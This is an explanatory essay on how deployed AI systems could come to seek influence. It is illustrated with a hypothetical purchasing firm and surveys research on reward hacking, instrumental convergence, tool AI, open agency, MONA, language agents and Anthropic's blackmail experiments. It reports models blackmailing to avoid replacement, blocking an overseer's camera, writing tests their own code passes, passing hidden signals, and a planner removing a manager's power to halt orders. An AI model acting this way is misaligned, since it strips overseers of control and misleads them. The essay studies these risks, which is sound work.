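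Harm from competition is different from influence-seeking inside a system, although the two can look alike from outside. Suppose purchasing software has replaced nearly all human buyers, and suppliers have to accept whatever terms it offers. This could happen because a planner calculated that controlling suppliers would help it reach its goal. It could also happen if every planner did only its assigned task, and shops kept choosing the cheapest service until few human buyers were left. Replacing the planners with ones that do not seek control would help only in the first case, because the planners in the second never sought it.

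Modular design offers little protection against the second kind of harm. Separate scoring keeps a forecaster from learning to seek influence, but an accurate forecaster still replaces the person who did the job. A system that people can inspect may even replace workers sooner, since managers will trust it more readily. The two kinds of harm can also reinforce each other. People are less likely to notice an influence-seeking planner once there are few human buyers left who know what a normal contract looks like.

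### Feedback during use

A deployed system can change the people and records that it later depends on. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied this in 2020 as "auto-induced distributional shift", in which an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. For example, a program that recommends articles may alter its readers' tastes or drive some readers away. If the remaining readers are easier to predict, its score rises. This creates an incentive to change the readership for a learning process that can find it, even if the developers did not intend this and trained the program only to predict the next click.

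In their simplest test, Krueger and his co-authors adapted the prisoner's dilemma so that an agent plays against its own future self. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward now and raises it at the next step, so an agent that learns only from immediate reward should never cooperate. They then added population-based training, in which several learners run side by side and an outer loop replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. Agents then sometimes learned to cooperate, because the loop selected them by the reward they collected over many steps. In a simulated recommendation service, strong outer-loop learners also improved their results by changing the population of users.

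Something similar happens when firms copy each other's configurations. Even if the purchasing firm's makers train every component on a short, local score, copying between firms can act as an outer loop that rewards long-term effects. If shops valued accurate grades, for example, copying could spread the supplier rater whose low grades come true because they drive suppliers into decline.

Krueger and his co-authors also tested a remedy in which they kept moving the learners between copies of the environment. A learner then no longer benefits from the changes it made, and the learners passed the test. The firm could do something similar by rotating its raters between regions each month. But the firm as a whole would still benefit, because its dependent suppliers stay with it whichever rater it uses. Shops choosing between firms would still reward that benefit.

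Feedback can also change a system's behaviour without training or copying. Pan calls one such effect in-context reward hacking. A language model with fixed weights uses the results of its earlier actions to do better on a measured objective, and causes more harmful side effects as it improves. The thesis includes the experiments on this effect that Pan and his co-authors first published in 2024.

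In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote posts for Twitter and revised them over several rounds to attract more engagement. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic, and two programs for measuring toxicity gave similar results. The effect remained when the prompt included an instruction to avoid toxic posts. Within Anthropic's Claude 3 family, the effect was stronger in larger models.

Another experiment used ToolEmu, a simulated environment in which a model carries out tasks with software tools, such as a payment service. The feedback here was error messages. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often worked around errors and continued the task, but they took more unsafe actions as they tried to get around more errors. When the researchers made errors more frequent, GPT-3.5 also broke more of its constraints.

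Pan and his co-authors then had four GPT-4 agents compete for engagement on Twitter. Competition increased both engagement and toxicity. In Price's equation, this is change within each system, but competition between systems caused it, so the fact that the equation adds the two terms doesn't show that they are independent causes. For the purchasing firms, the result suggests that a message writer might become more aggressive after reading that a rival won the last contract, long before any firm goes out of business.

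Posting toxic content is not influence-seeking, since it gains no lasting control over anyone. The ToolEmu results come closer because a model that works around a payment error may take a decision that belonged to its user. The models in these experiments are several generations old. Newer ones may be better at keeping to their constraints or at finding ways around errors. The trend with model size in Claude 3 gives some reason to worry about the latter.

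### Breeding for obedience

Christiano argues that natural selection is a rather weak analogy for training AI, because people can shape the result on purpose, and he prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely stay that way across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of them ran the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might not break down until abilities were far beyond those of current humans.

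The same reply partly works for deployed systems. Shops can refuse to renew their contracts with a purchasing firm that ignores instructions, and over many renewals this should make obedience common. Hendrycks does not find the contrast between natural and artificial selection useful, because buyers under competitive pressure mostly choose what keeps them in business. But buyers have some freedom, and a purchasing system that ignored its budget would presumably lose customers quickly.

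A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, answered the breeding argument with the example of a tiger's coat. Tigers are bright orange, which hardly matters for hunting because their prey can't easily tell orange from green. Selection acted on what the prey could see and left the rest free to vary. Breeders similarly gave bulldogs and pugs the faces people wanted, but the dogs have difficulty breathing. AI systems can vary in many more ways than dogs, so they may have many more traits that nobody is watching.

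Another participant in that discussion replied that AI developers have advantages that dog breeders lack. Developers can specify the desired output for billions of inputs, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions that fit the data rather than arbitrary ones, so training is less likely to produce bizarre behavior in cases nobody checks. These advantages don't help if people would dislike the simplest function that fits the data, or if the developers chose the wrong data.

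Shops see prices and deliveries but rarely the suppliers' contracts, so they usually don't notice when suppliers are dependent. If a configuration gains 5% a month from dependent suppliers, but shops leave when they learn about the contracts, the advantage disappears once enough shops find out.

```
(1 + 0.05) x (1 - share of shops that leave each month)  =  1
share of shops that leave each month                     =  4.8%
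```

Publishing the terms of supplier contracts might therefore be enough to stop the spread, but shops would have to care about those terms, and they are the ones getting the discounts. Unlike a dog breeder, who owns the dogs and chooses every mating, the shops make choices whose cost falls on the suppliers. Publication would also favour firms that gain the same control in ways the terms don't reveal, such as always placing orders just large enough to keep a supplier from seeking other customers.

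### Regulation and time

Even if shops don't care, regulators can ban exclusive contracts or tax them until a firm with dependent suppliers grows more slowly than its rivals. If a rule turned a 5% monthly advantage into a 5% disadvantage, a configuration with half the market would fall back to 1% in about 90 months. It would fall faster if the regulator ordered firms to remove the configuration.

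The trait would not disappear if firms kept rediscovering it. Suppose 0.2% of the other configurations acquire it each month through ordinary redesign. Its share then settles at 0.2% divided by 5%, which is 4%. Regulators would have to keep inspecting, but their inspections would keep the trait rare.

Hendrycks himself cites American aviation, where regulators approve aircraft designs before they enter service and deaths in commercial flying have fallen by 95% over two decades. Critch also thinks structural remedies can work. He recommends reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and designing interactions between companies to reward cooperation, and he points out that some agent-agnostic processes protect people. The main weakness is that companies can move to countries with looser rules, as they do in his third story, and a purchasing service is easier to move abroad than an airport.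 A country can still regulate which services its own shops may use, which would limit the benefit of moving.

Selection among deployed systems also needs many rounds, and there have been few so far. The table of months is based on shops reconsidering their contracts monthly. If they did so once a year, a configuration with a 5% advantage per renewal would need 94 years to go from 1% to half the market, and even one with a 20% advantage would need 25. Purchasing technology would change greatly in that time. Hendrycks replies that the number of generations matters rather than the number of years, since AI developers can produce new versions very quickly. But a shop still needs several deliveries to find out how well a new version serves it.

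That limit would loosen if the shops also automated their choices. A program that compared purchasing firms every day and switched whenever another looked 5% better would fit 94 rounds into about three months. Switching that fast would favour firms whose benefits arrive within days, so a firm that spent its first year paying for exclusive contracts would lose its shops long before the contracts paid off.

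## What a capable planner adds

Selection needs many rounds to make an influence-seeking action common, but a planner can find such an action in a single search, even if an engineer wrote the planner by hand and nobody compared it with another version. The planner predicts what each available plan would achieve and picks the best one. If control over something makes success more likely, the best plan may begin by gaining that control. Gaining control would then be an instrumental step, which is an action a planner chooses because it helps with a further goal.

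### An order that a person can halt

Suppose the purchasing firm lets a manager halt any order still under way. The planner has to buy heaters that arrive in weekly instalments, and its goal is a complete delivery. Each week there is a 5% chance that the manager halts the order, for reasons the planner cannot predict.

The planner's one alternative is to have the message writer first offer the supplier a contract that neither side can cancel. If the supplier accepts, the manager can no longer halt the order. Suppliers refuse 10% of the time and the order then falls through, so this plan succeeds 90% of the time however long the deliveries take.

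| Length of the order | Ordinary plan succeeds | Binding contract succeeds | Planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 95% | 90% | Ordinary plan |
| 2 weeks | 90.25% | 90% | Ordinary plan |
| 3 weeks | 86% | 90% | Binding contract |
| 10 weeks | 60% | 90% | Binding contract |

This planner needs only two probabilities and an instruction to choose the larger. It does not need a concept of a manager or of control. Separate scoring kept the firm's profit out of the rater's training, but that method does not apply here because the planner is not trained. Its choice follows from the goal, the length of the order and the way the firm works.

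If the manager halts an order with probability *h* each week and the contract succeeds with probability *s*, the contract is the better choice once the chance of no halt in *n* weeks, (1 − *h*)ⁿ, falls below *s*.

```
n > ln(s) / ln(1 - h)

s = 0.90, h = 0.01:   n > 10.5    contract wins from week 11
s = 0.90, h = 0.05:   n > 2.05    contract wins from week 3
s = 0.90, h = 0.20:   n > 0.47    contract wins from week 1
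```

The more often people halt orders, the more the planner gains by removing their power to do so. A manager is therefore fairly safe from this planner only if they hardly ever intervene.

The result also depends on how the goal counts a halted order. The manager may have had good reasons to halt it, such as a warm winter. If a halted order earned just over 75% of the credit for a completed one, the ordinary plan would score higher even over ten weeks. But a planner with that goal would also have less reason to avoid orders that the manager is likely to halt.

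### Three ways to change the choice

Engineers can shorten the planner's horizon, remove actions from its list, or penalize steps that take decisions away from people. For the ten-week order, these changes give the following scores.

| Change to the planner | Ordinary plan | Binding contract | Planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.90 | Binding contract |
| It plans two weeks at a time | 0.9025 | 0.90 | Ordinary plan |
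| Binding contracts are not on its list | 0.60 | Not available | Ordinary plan |
| Binding contracts cost 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Binding contract |
| Binding contracts cost 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.55 | Ordinary plan |

The two-week horizon keeps the planner on the ordinary plan by a margin of only a quarter of a percentage point. If the firm installs a more persuasive message writer and suppliers accept the contract 91% of the time, the planner switches to the contract, even though nobody has changed the planner. The short horizon also lowers reliability by 30 percentage points, because five ordinary two-week plans in a row complete the order only 60% of the time. The firm's engineers will therefore have an obvious reason to lengthen the horizon.

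The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, thinks short-term goals might well help. But he expects demand for long-term planners anyway, since people have long-term goals and will want to automate running factories and companies.

Removing an action from the list doesn't stop the planner from using others with the same effect. The planner might order heaters in the firm's own colours, which the supplier can't resell and so won't let anyone cancel. It might also ask for the whole delivery in one week, a plan made up entirely of ordinary actions. This plan succeeds 95% of the time, more often than the contract, because it leaves the manager one chance to intervene instead of ten.

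A penalty can cover effects as well as named actions, provided someone can measure the effects. But a fixed penalty only delays the switch. With a penalty of 0.20, the planner chooses the contract from the seventh week instead of the third. Ruling out the contract for orders of any length would take a penalty of at least 0.90, which amounts to a ban.

### Means that suit many goals

The comparison doesn't depend on the heaters. A planner whose goal was to find less wasteful packaging would face the same one if its plan took ten weeks and a halt would ruin it. This is the instrumental convergence that Bostrom described in 2012, following a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro. Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as a number of options, since an agent with more options is more likely to have one that suits its goal. Alexander Turner and his co-authors proved that in finite, fully known environments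 with certain symmetries, the optimal policies for most goals tend to keep more options open if the agent gives enough weight to the distant future.

Carlsmith regards this convergence as an empirical tendency with possible exceptions. One of his examples is an AI that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, wrongly supplies only one of two towns. That may do serious harm, but the AI is not seeking power unless it also, for example, breaks into other computers to improve its calculations or resists people who try to take back the grid.

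Some critics point out that people plan all the time without grabbing power. Carlsmith answers that this depends partly on how much effort it takes to gain power. Few people think it worth devoting themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Similarly, the planner leaves the manager's power alone in a two-week order, where removing it would lose slightly more than it gained.

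A planner could also be designed to skip plans that gain control. Carlsmith doubts that this is easy in a system that understands how control would serve its goal, because its search would have to ignore that benefit every time. A hand-written planner has an advantage here because engineers can see and edit its list of actions, but they can remove only the routes to control that they have thought of.

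Carlsmith limits his argument to planners with "strategic awareness", whose model of the world covers what they could do with more power over people and their surroundings. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, lacks this because its model covers only the game. The halting example requires only a table of past completion rates, with one row for ordinary orders and one for binding contracts. Strategic awareness matters because a planner that has it could invent steps that nobody has recorded before.

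### Plans without an agent

If the danger lies in acting on a plan, perhaps AI should only make plans. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He was criticising the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he thought simply assumed that advanced AI would be an agent. He contrasted two kinds of program.

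```
Tool:    1. Find the action that scores best.   2. Show it to a person and explain it.
Agent:   1. Find the action that scores best.   2. Carry it out.
```

Google Maps is a tool in this sense. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, and that a tool has no reason to deceive anyone because nothing in it aims at getting the plan carried out. A tool that needs more data can recommend collecting it. He accepted that people might build agents to gain power quickly, but thought the answer was security against reckless builders.

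Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that much software already acts without human approval. Cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs buy shares within microseconds, because waiting for a person would take too long. Developers have since built many agents, as he would have expected.

His other objection is about the step where the tool explains its plan. People have little use for a plan they can't follow, so developers will want plans that people understand and accept. Once the search scores plans partly by their effect on the reader, it is searching for ways to influence the reader. Yudkowsky borrowed an illustration from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program only shows the patient a report that death is certain and near, but the patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

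In the halting example, both kinds of program find the binding contract in step 1. With a tool, the manager can see that the firm would be unable to cancel the contract, and can reject the plan. This is a substantial gain as long as the score covers only the delivery. If the engineers add the manager's acceptance to the score, perhaps because managers keep rejecting good plans, the planner can score higher by describing the contract as a "guaranteed delivery slot".

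*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story about a system with even less agency. A language model has no memory or goals of its own, and can do only about as much thinking as a human does in ten seconds. Its user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests two shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code. The model was trained to give good answers, and a program that tries many ideas at once is a good answer, so it can write one without any goal of becoming an agent.

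In the story, the user reads the program and decides not to run it. The essay concedes that refusing would be harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the program run, so the story partly supports Karnofsky. If the user did run it, the essay says, the program might crash or place a dozen silly orders, but it might also add a memory, coordinate its copies and keep improving itself. That last outcome needs a long series of lucky steps, and the essay presents no experiment. Its more modest point is easier to accept and applies to the purchasing firm. A planner that keeps no memory from one day to the next can still propose a standing instruction to reorder from one supplier every week, and that instruction will persist after the planner has forgotten it.

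### Letting others assess and decide

*The Open Agency Model* (Drexler, 2023) extends the separation of planning from action to work too large for one program and one reader. Several models propose different plans in response to a request, most of which are discarded. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and people can take part in the choice. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while monitors check the results and prompt revisions. The work is divided by role, and a very capable model could fill any of the roles.

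A single opaque agent's plan may exist only in its internal calculations, whereas the planner in an open agency has to write its plan down in a form that the components carrying it out can use, so critics can read it too. Drexler adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. In the purchasing firm, the message writer can't offer a binding contract unless the plan includes that instruction, and a critic can search every plan for such instructions.

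Having several planners helps less than one might expect. If eight planners all aim at complete delivery over ten weeks, each will find that the binding contract succeeds more often. Their plans may differ in suppliers and dates but share the step that removes the manager's power, because that step is useful for many purposes. Critics have the same problem if the firm scores them on deliveries. At least one critic needs a different task, such as listing the decisions that people could no longer change once the plan began.

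One commenter on Drexler's post pointed out that choosing among proposals conveys very little about what the chooser wants. Even a choice from four billion plans carries only 32 bits, or four bytes, while a serious plan contains thousands of bytes. A manager who picks one of eight plans supplies three bits, and the planners supply the rest. The commenter suggested repeated feedback instead, in which people compare two plans, the planner revises, and they compare again. This would give people more influence over the plan but also give the planner more chances to learn what people fail to notice.

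Other commenters doubted that well-behaved components would make a well-behaved system. One wrote that the components might still compete for larger budgets, and another noted that corporations and ant colonies can be very hard to redirect although they consist of many parts. Drexler's model doesn't rule out either problem, and he asks for continued vigilance. He makes the weaker claim that imperfect safeguards do more good when roles are separate and each action is small.

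### Search with a known goal

Engineers can also write the search themselves. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a program that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on a goal represented inside it. Training can produce a network that is itself an optimiser, called a mesa-optimiser. Its goal is whatever happened to work in training. An agent trained in mazes where every door is red may learn to seek doors or red things, and its training score can't show which.

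"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives a simple model of when training would favour a network that searches. Suppose training can supply *P* bits of optimisation, spread over *N* kinds of situation that each need different behaviour. Giving the network a search worth *x* bits in every situation uses *f*(*x*) of those *P* bits.

```
optimisation per situation  =  (P - f(x)) / N  +  x

P = 1,000, x = 20, f(x) = 100 (invented figures):
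                    without search       with search
N = 2                    500            450 + 20 = 470
N = 10                   100             90 + 20 = 110
```

On these figures, tuning fixed habits works better in training than producing a network that searches, until *N*, the number of kinds of situation, passes five. After that, producing a network that searches works better. Narrow tasks should therefore make hidden search less likely, and Hubinger and colleagues mention Drexler's services as a possible way to keep tasks narrow.

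Hand-written search should also help, because a network gains less from developing its own search if the program around it already searches. The best chess and Go programs at the time combined hand-written search with a trained network that judged which moves looked promising. If the purchasing firm built its planner this way, anyone could read the planner's goal, horizon and list of actions.

But the planner in the halting example is such a program. Its goal is known and harmless, and its search is a few lines of code, yet it still removes the manager's power over a ten-week order. Hand-written search deals with the danger of an unknown goal, but control can still be useful for achieving a known one. Because the search is hand-written, engineers can predict when that will happen and test each remedy before they use it.

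The trained part also needs watching, because a network that learns from past orders which plans look promising may rate binding contracts highly because they were completed more often. The search would then favour these contracts even with a two-week horizon, since its short-term score would include the network's rating, which reflects their long-term benefit.

### Rewarding approval instead of results

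Reinforcement learning normally makes an action more likely if it leads to reward, even many steps later, so a trained planner could learn to sign a binding contract in week one for the sake of a delivery in week ten. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes rewarding each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval. The overseer judges whether the step looks good for the future, so any foresight has to come from the overseer.

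```

ordinary order    binding contract
Ordinary training: delivered by week ten         0.60              0.90
MONA: manager's approval in week one             0.80              0.30
```

The approval figures are invented, and they assume the manager sees that the contract removes her power to halt the order and rates it lower for that reason. Ordinary training favours the contract, while MONA favours the ordinary order. MONA would also work if she did not see why the contract might be harmful, as long as she saw no particular benefit in it, because the planner would then get no extra reward for choosing it.

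Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three settings. Ordinary training produced an unwanted strategy in each, and MONA prevented it. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and it learned to write undemanding tests that its own code would pass. In the second, which involved loan applications, a model learned to pass hidden information about applicants from one step to the next. The third is the closest to the halting example. An agent moved boxes around a grid under a camera that should have stopped it after one box had gone down a hole, and it learned to block the camera first.

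These tasks were small, and the researchers knew what the unwanted strategy was. But they do show that training can leave out an instrumental step without anyone having to recognise it, which neither a list of forbidden actions nor a penalty on named steps can do. MONA also leaves out good long-term strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate, and it could fail if approval came to depend on results. A manager who noticed that orders with binding contracts usually arrived might start approving them for that reason. Her approval would then reward the planner in week one for a result expected in week ten.

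### Judging plans that nobody could have made

Open agencies and MONA both depend on whether people, or models working for them, can assess plans they could not have produced. This is sometimes easy. The manager may not know how to schedule deliveries to 200 shops, but she can read a clause about cancellation.

Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky included harder cases. An accurate explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a move would be a tree of billions of positions. If a program proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people could not check that the protein would fold as claimed. Training has a similar problem, because human ratings reflect what people want only while people can see what is going on. Carlsmith describes a robot that learned from such ratings and put its hand where it only appeared to grasp an object.

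An assessor who misses few bad plans may still give little protection if the planner can search for the ones she misses. If the planner could remove the manager's power in fifty different ways, and the assessor had an independent 5% chance of overlooking each, the chance that she would overlook at least one is about 92%.

```
planner proposes one of them at random:            5% chance that it passes
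planner can search for one that she overlooks:     1 - 0.95^50  =  92%
```

Her errors probably wouldn't be independent, so the second figure is probably too high. Still, the firm has good reason to keep her verdicts out of the planner's goal and to stop the planner from testing drafts on her, because a planner that doesn't know what she overlooks is much closer to the first case.

It also helps to ask assessors a narrower question. The manager may be unable to tell whether a plan is the best one available, but she can ask which orders she could still halt in week five and what that would cost. Another program can check the answer against the contracts. This check would expose the non-cancellable contract, the heaters in the firm's colours and the delivery squeezed into one week. It would miss a supplier that gradually gives up its other customers, because no document records that loss of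 choice.

### From one step to a lasting pattern

A planner that signs one binding contract has taken one instrumental step. The contract ends once the heaters arrive, and the manager regains control over later orders. But an influence-seeking pattern has to recur and tend to increase its own influence. Carlsmith draws a related distinction, noting that a system can plan towards a goal during a task without having any goal between tasks.

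This choice can easily recur. If the firm starts a fresh copy of the planner for every order, each copy facing a ten-week order will choose the contract for the same reason as the one before, so the manager loses control over every long order. Engineers can still end this quickly by changing the horizon or the list, because none of the planner's actions protect the way it chooses.

The step becomes harder to remove if the firm learns from it. Suppose the firm's first planner uses binding contracts for half of its ten-week orders. Of 100 such orders, about 45 of the 50 with contracts and 30 of the 50 without them will succeed. If the firm saves the successful plans as examples and the next planner imitates them, 60% of its plans will use contracts. Each further round multiplies the odds that a plan uses a contract by about 1.5, so the share reaches 88% after five rounds. The step was first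 found by search, but selecting successful plans keeps it in use even if a later planner can no longer work out why it helps.

A broader goal can also make lasting control worthwhile. Suppose the planner could ask head office to abolish the manager's halting power. The request sets the planner's goal back as much as losing three orders would, and it succeeds 80% of the time. If it fails, the planner goes back to binding contracts.

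```
                           contracts only      request first
1 ten-week order                0.9            0.98 - 3  =  -2.02
50 ten-week orders             45              49 - 3    =  46
```

The request would be absurd for a single order, but for a planner responsible for a year's orders it becomes worthwhile from the 38th order onwards. Head office may see only a sensible proposal to reduce delays. If it agrees, nobody can halt later orders, including those from a planner with a worse goal. If the firm also relied on the manager's halting power to stop a faulty planner, removing that power would entrench the planner further.

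### Planning by the whole firm

The firm might try to avoid all this by doing without a planner. Carlsmith uses the job of a chief executive to show why that may not work. One system generates business plans, another predicts their effect on the company's long-term earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. The combined system tries to maximise earnings within the law because its designers connected the parts for that purpose, even though none of the parts has that goal.

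The purchasing firm could do the same with simpler parts. One program fills in order templates, another looks up how often similar orders succeeded, and a rule sends out the order with the highest success rate. If one template includes a binding contract, this system will choose it for a ten-week order, as the planner did. An inspector looking for a component that searches through plans would not find one.

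An open agency is a composite planner of the same kind, since its proposers supply the options and its critics supply the scores. Engineers can deliberately connect components so that they plan together, even if Drexler is right that several rational agents need not form a single agent. The most important limits for the purchasing firm would therefore be those on the whole system: the period over which results count towards its success, the commitments it can make, and the decisions that stay with people.

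Carlsmith sees an advantage in modularity here, because a person can do one of the jobs in the composite and so act as a check. He also expects pressure to replace that person as the other parts get faster. If the person's work doesn't constrain what the system does, it may not matter whether a person or a program does it. The halting example, for instance, would turn out the same with a manager who approved every plan within a minute.

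## When the components are general-purpose trained models

If the purchasing firm replaces that manager with a program, it will probably choose a large language model, quite possibly the one that already writes its letters and proposes its orders. The case for modular design assumed narrow components, such as a forecaster that uses only past sales data. Engineers now more often build a system from several copies of a general model, giving each copy its own prompt and permissions. Although no training signal covers the whole firm, the developer trained the model as a whole, often by reinforcement learning on long tasks. When the firm installs the model, it also gets whatever tendencies that training produced.

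### One model behind many services

Critics now often object that Drexler's 2019 report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The omission is forgivable, since the report appeared just before OpenAI's GPT-2. But the report left the impression that developers would train a separate system for each job in the economy, using only as much computation as the job needed. Training each system separately is very wasteful if good performance requires an enormous training run.

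In a hypothetical example, a system built from scratch costs $1 trillion per task. A general model costs $999 billion, plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task.

```
separate systems:   $1,000 billion x number of tasks
shared model:       $999 billion + $1 billion x number of tasks

1 task:     $1,000 billion  against  $1,000 billion
10 tasks:  $10,000 billion  against  $1,009 billion
```

Few companies can afford to train a general-purpose model, so a handful of developers will supply the models behind most services. A fault in one of those models can then turn up in services that seem unrelated. Concentration also helps, because a developer that finds a fault can correct it in the model itself.

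Specialised systems still make sense where they are cheaper to run. The purchasing firm might keep its small forecaster and use a general model only for the planner, the message writer and the auditor. Developers can also still fit general models to particular roles, as Drexler later pointed out. But a role only describes what the firm wants from the model, which may have learned to do many other things.

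Using general-purpose trained models as components weakens separate scoring most. The firm can choose not to train its message writer on profit, but the developer of the underlying model may already have rewarded it for finishing thousands of long tasks, some of which went better when it obtained wider permissions. Any tendency to seek permissions that the model learned this way would carry over into the firm's system.

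Narrow interfaces keep more of their value. A rater that can return only forty letter grades cannot threaten a supplier, however capable its model is. But if the rater and planner are copies of one model, they might be able to hide messages in the grades without first developing a shared code, which separately trained components lacked. If each copy would choose the same unusual pattern of grades to mark a dependent supplier, the planner could recognise the rater's pattern without joint training.

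### The case for language agents

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the same technology. They use "language agent" to mean a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores the agent's goals, beliefs, plans and observations as ordinary sentences. People write the program, so they decide what input the model receives and what happens to its output.

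Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town in which each resident has a written backstory. A language model rated the residents' memories for importance, drew general conclusions from them and planned each resident's day. One resident woke up planning to run in a local election, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

Language agents should be easier to direct than agents trained by reinforcement learning alone. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over instead. The owner of a language agent can write "put the red brick on the blue one", and the model recognizes that flipping the brick doesn't satisfy the instruction.

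Language agents should also confuse means with ends less often. Agents that had learned to open chests where keys were scarce kept collecting keys where they were plentiful, as if keys were the goal. A language agent that knows what keys are for should stop when it has enough. The same confusion could cause influence-seeking, because power is useful for so many goals that an agent might come to want it for its own sake. If an agent does plan to take control, people or simpler AI systems can read the plan and stop it.

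Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that humanity loses control of artificial general intelligence if someone builds it. They give two versions, which differ in how much language agents help.

| Step | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
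| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give two illustrative figures for the fall in risk, about 200-fold and fivefold. The difference comes entirely from how they interpret "very substantially" and "moderately". Both figures also reflect a judgement that developers will use language agents widely.

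They consider whether the underlying model might have goals of its own. In their example, someone asks an agent built on an advanced model, GPT-10, to organise a Valentine's Day party, and the model writes a plan that secretly serves a different goal. They think the model would find this very difficult. Nobody tells it that its answers control an agent or how the agent works, so it has no reason to mislead and wouldn't know which misleading answers would help. Its weights don't change during use, so it could pursue a long scheme only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

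Owners could also take precautions. They could improve the agent's memory and tools but keep a simpler model, have GPT-4 grade every plan for danger, or let the agent act only if ten copies of the model recommended the same plan.

### Does the model know that it is part of an agent?

A commenter objected that developers would train models specifically to act as agents. The reply was that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't count such a system as a language agent, and that unsafe alternatives don't make their own design unsafe. This is a fair defence of the design, but it limits what the argument implies about current systems, because developers often do train them for long tasks with tools. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also concede that language agents may struggle with tasks that require practice and experimentation, which would give developers a reason to return to reinforcement learning.

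A reader of the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper noted that Christiano had worked on a scheme with some similarities to language agents and had worried about attacks on its base model. The protections he proposed had significant drawbacks, and the reader saw no similar discussion for language agents.

Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, grants that language agents may be easier to align, but objects that this also helps criminals and hostile states. The purchasing firm's owner could write "make every supplier depend on us". Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replies that the comparison should be with a world that lacks the safety method. Surveillance and cancer detection would improve in either world, and Yum's list of harms omits the loss of control that language agents are supposed to prevent. Yum's objection is also mostly separate from Christiano's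 concern about influence that the task does not need, because Yum mainly discusses influence that someone asked for.

Goldstein does not think alignment is easy in general. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have raised several challenges to its viability, including that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human goals.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment, in which a model deliberately chooses a harmful action. In the best-known scenario, the model faced replacement and knew about an engineer's affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic tested 16 models, and models from every developer misbehaved in at least some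 cases when misbehaving was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

A model that uses blackmail to stay in service is seeking influence, since it tries to control a decision that belongs to other people. No redesign loop had selected these agents for blackmail, so the tendency came from the models themselves.

The percentages come from tests that left the models almost no other way out, so they don't measure how often models would blackmail people in ordinary work. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's statement at the time that it knew of no such case in real use. Another objection is that the models were only playing the part of an evil AI in a story. The Next Web (2026) answered that the harm is the same either way.

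Later research at Anthropic partly supports the story explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the Claude 4 models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use. When the model acted as an agent, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A firm that calls its components "Planner" and "Auditor" might also weaken the effect of their safety training.

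Kutasov and colleagues then tried to train the misbehaviour away. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Examples in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas matched the best result from the temptation examples with one twenty-eighth as much text.

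*Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's own summary of the work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training, even though it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. The purchasing firm therefore can't rely on a well-known safety test to choose a model, because the developer may have trained the model on very similar scenarios.

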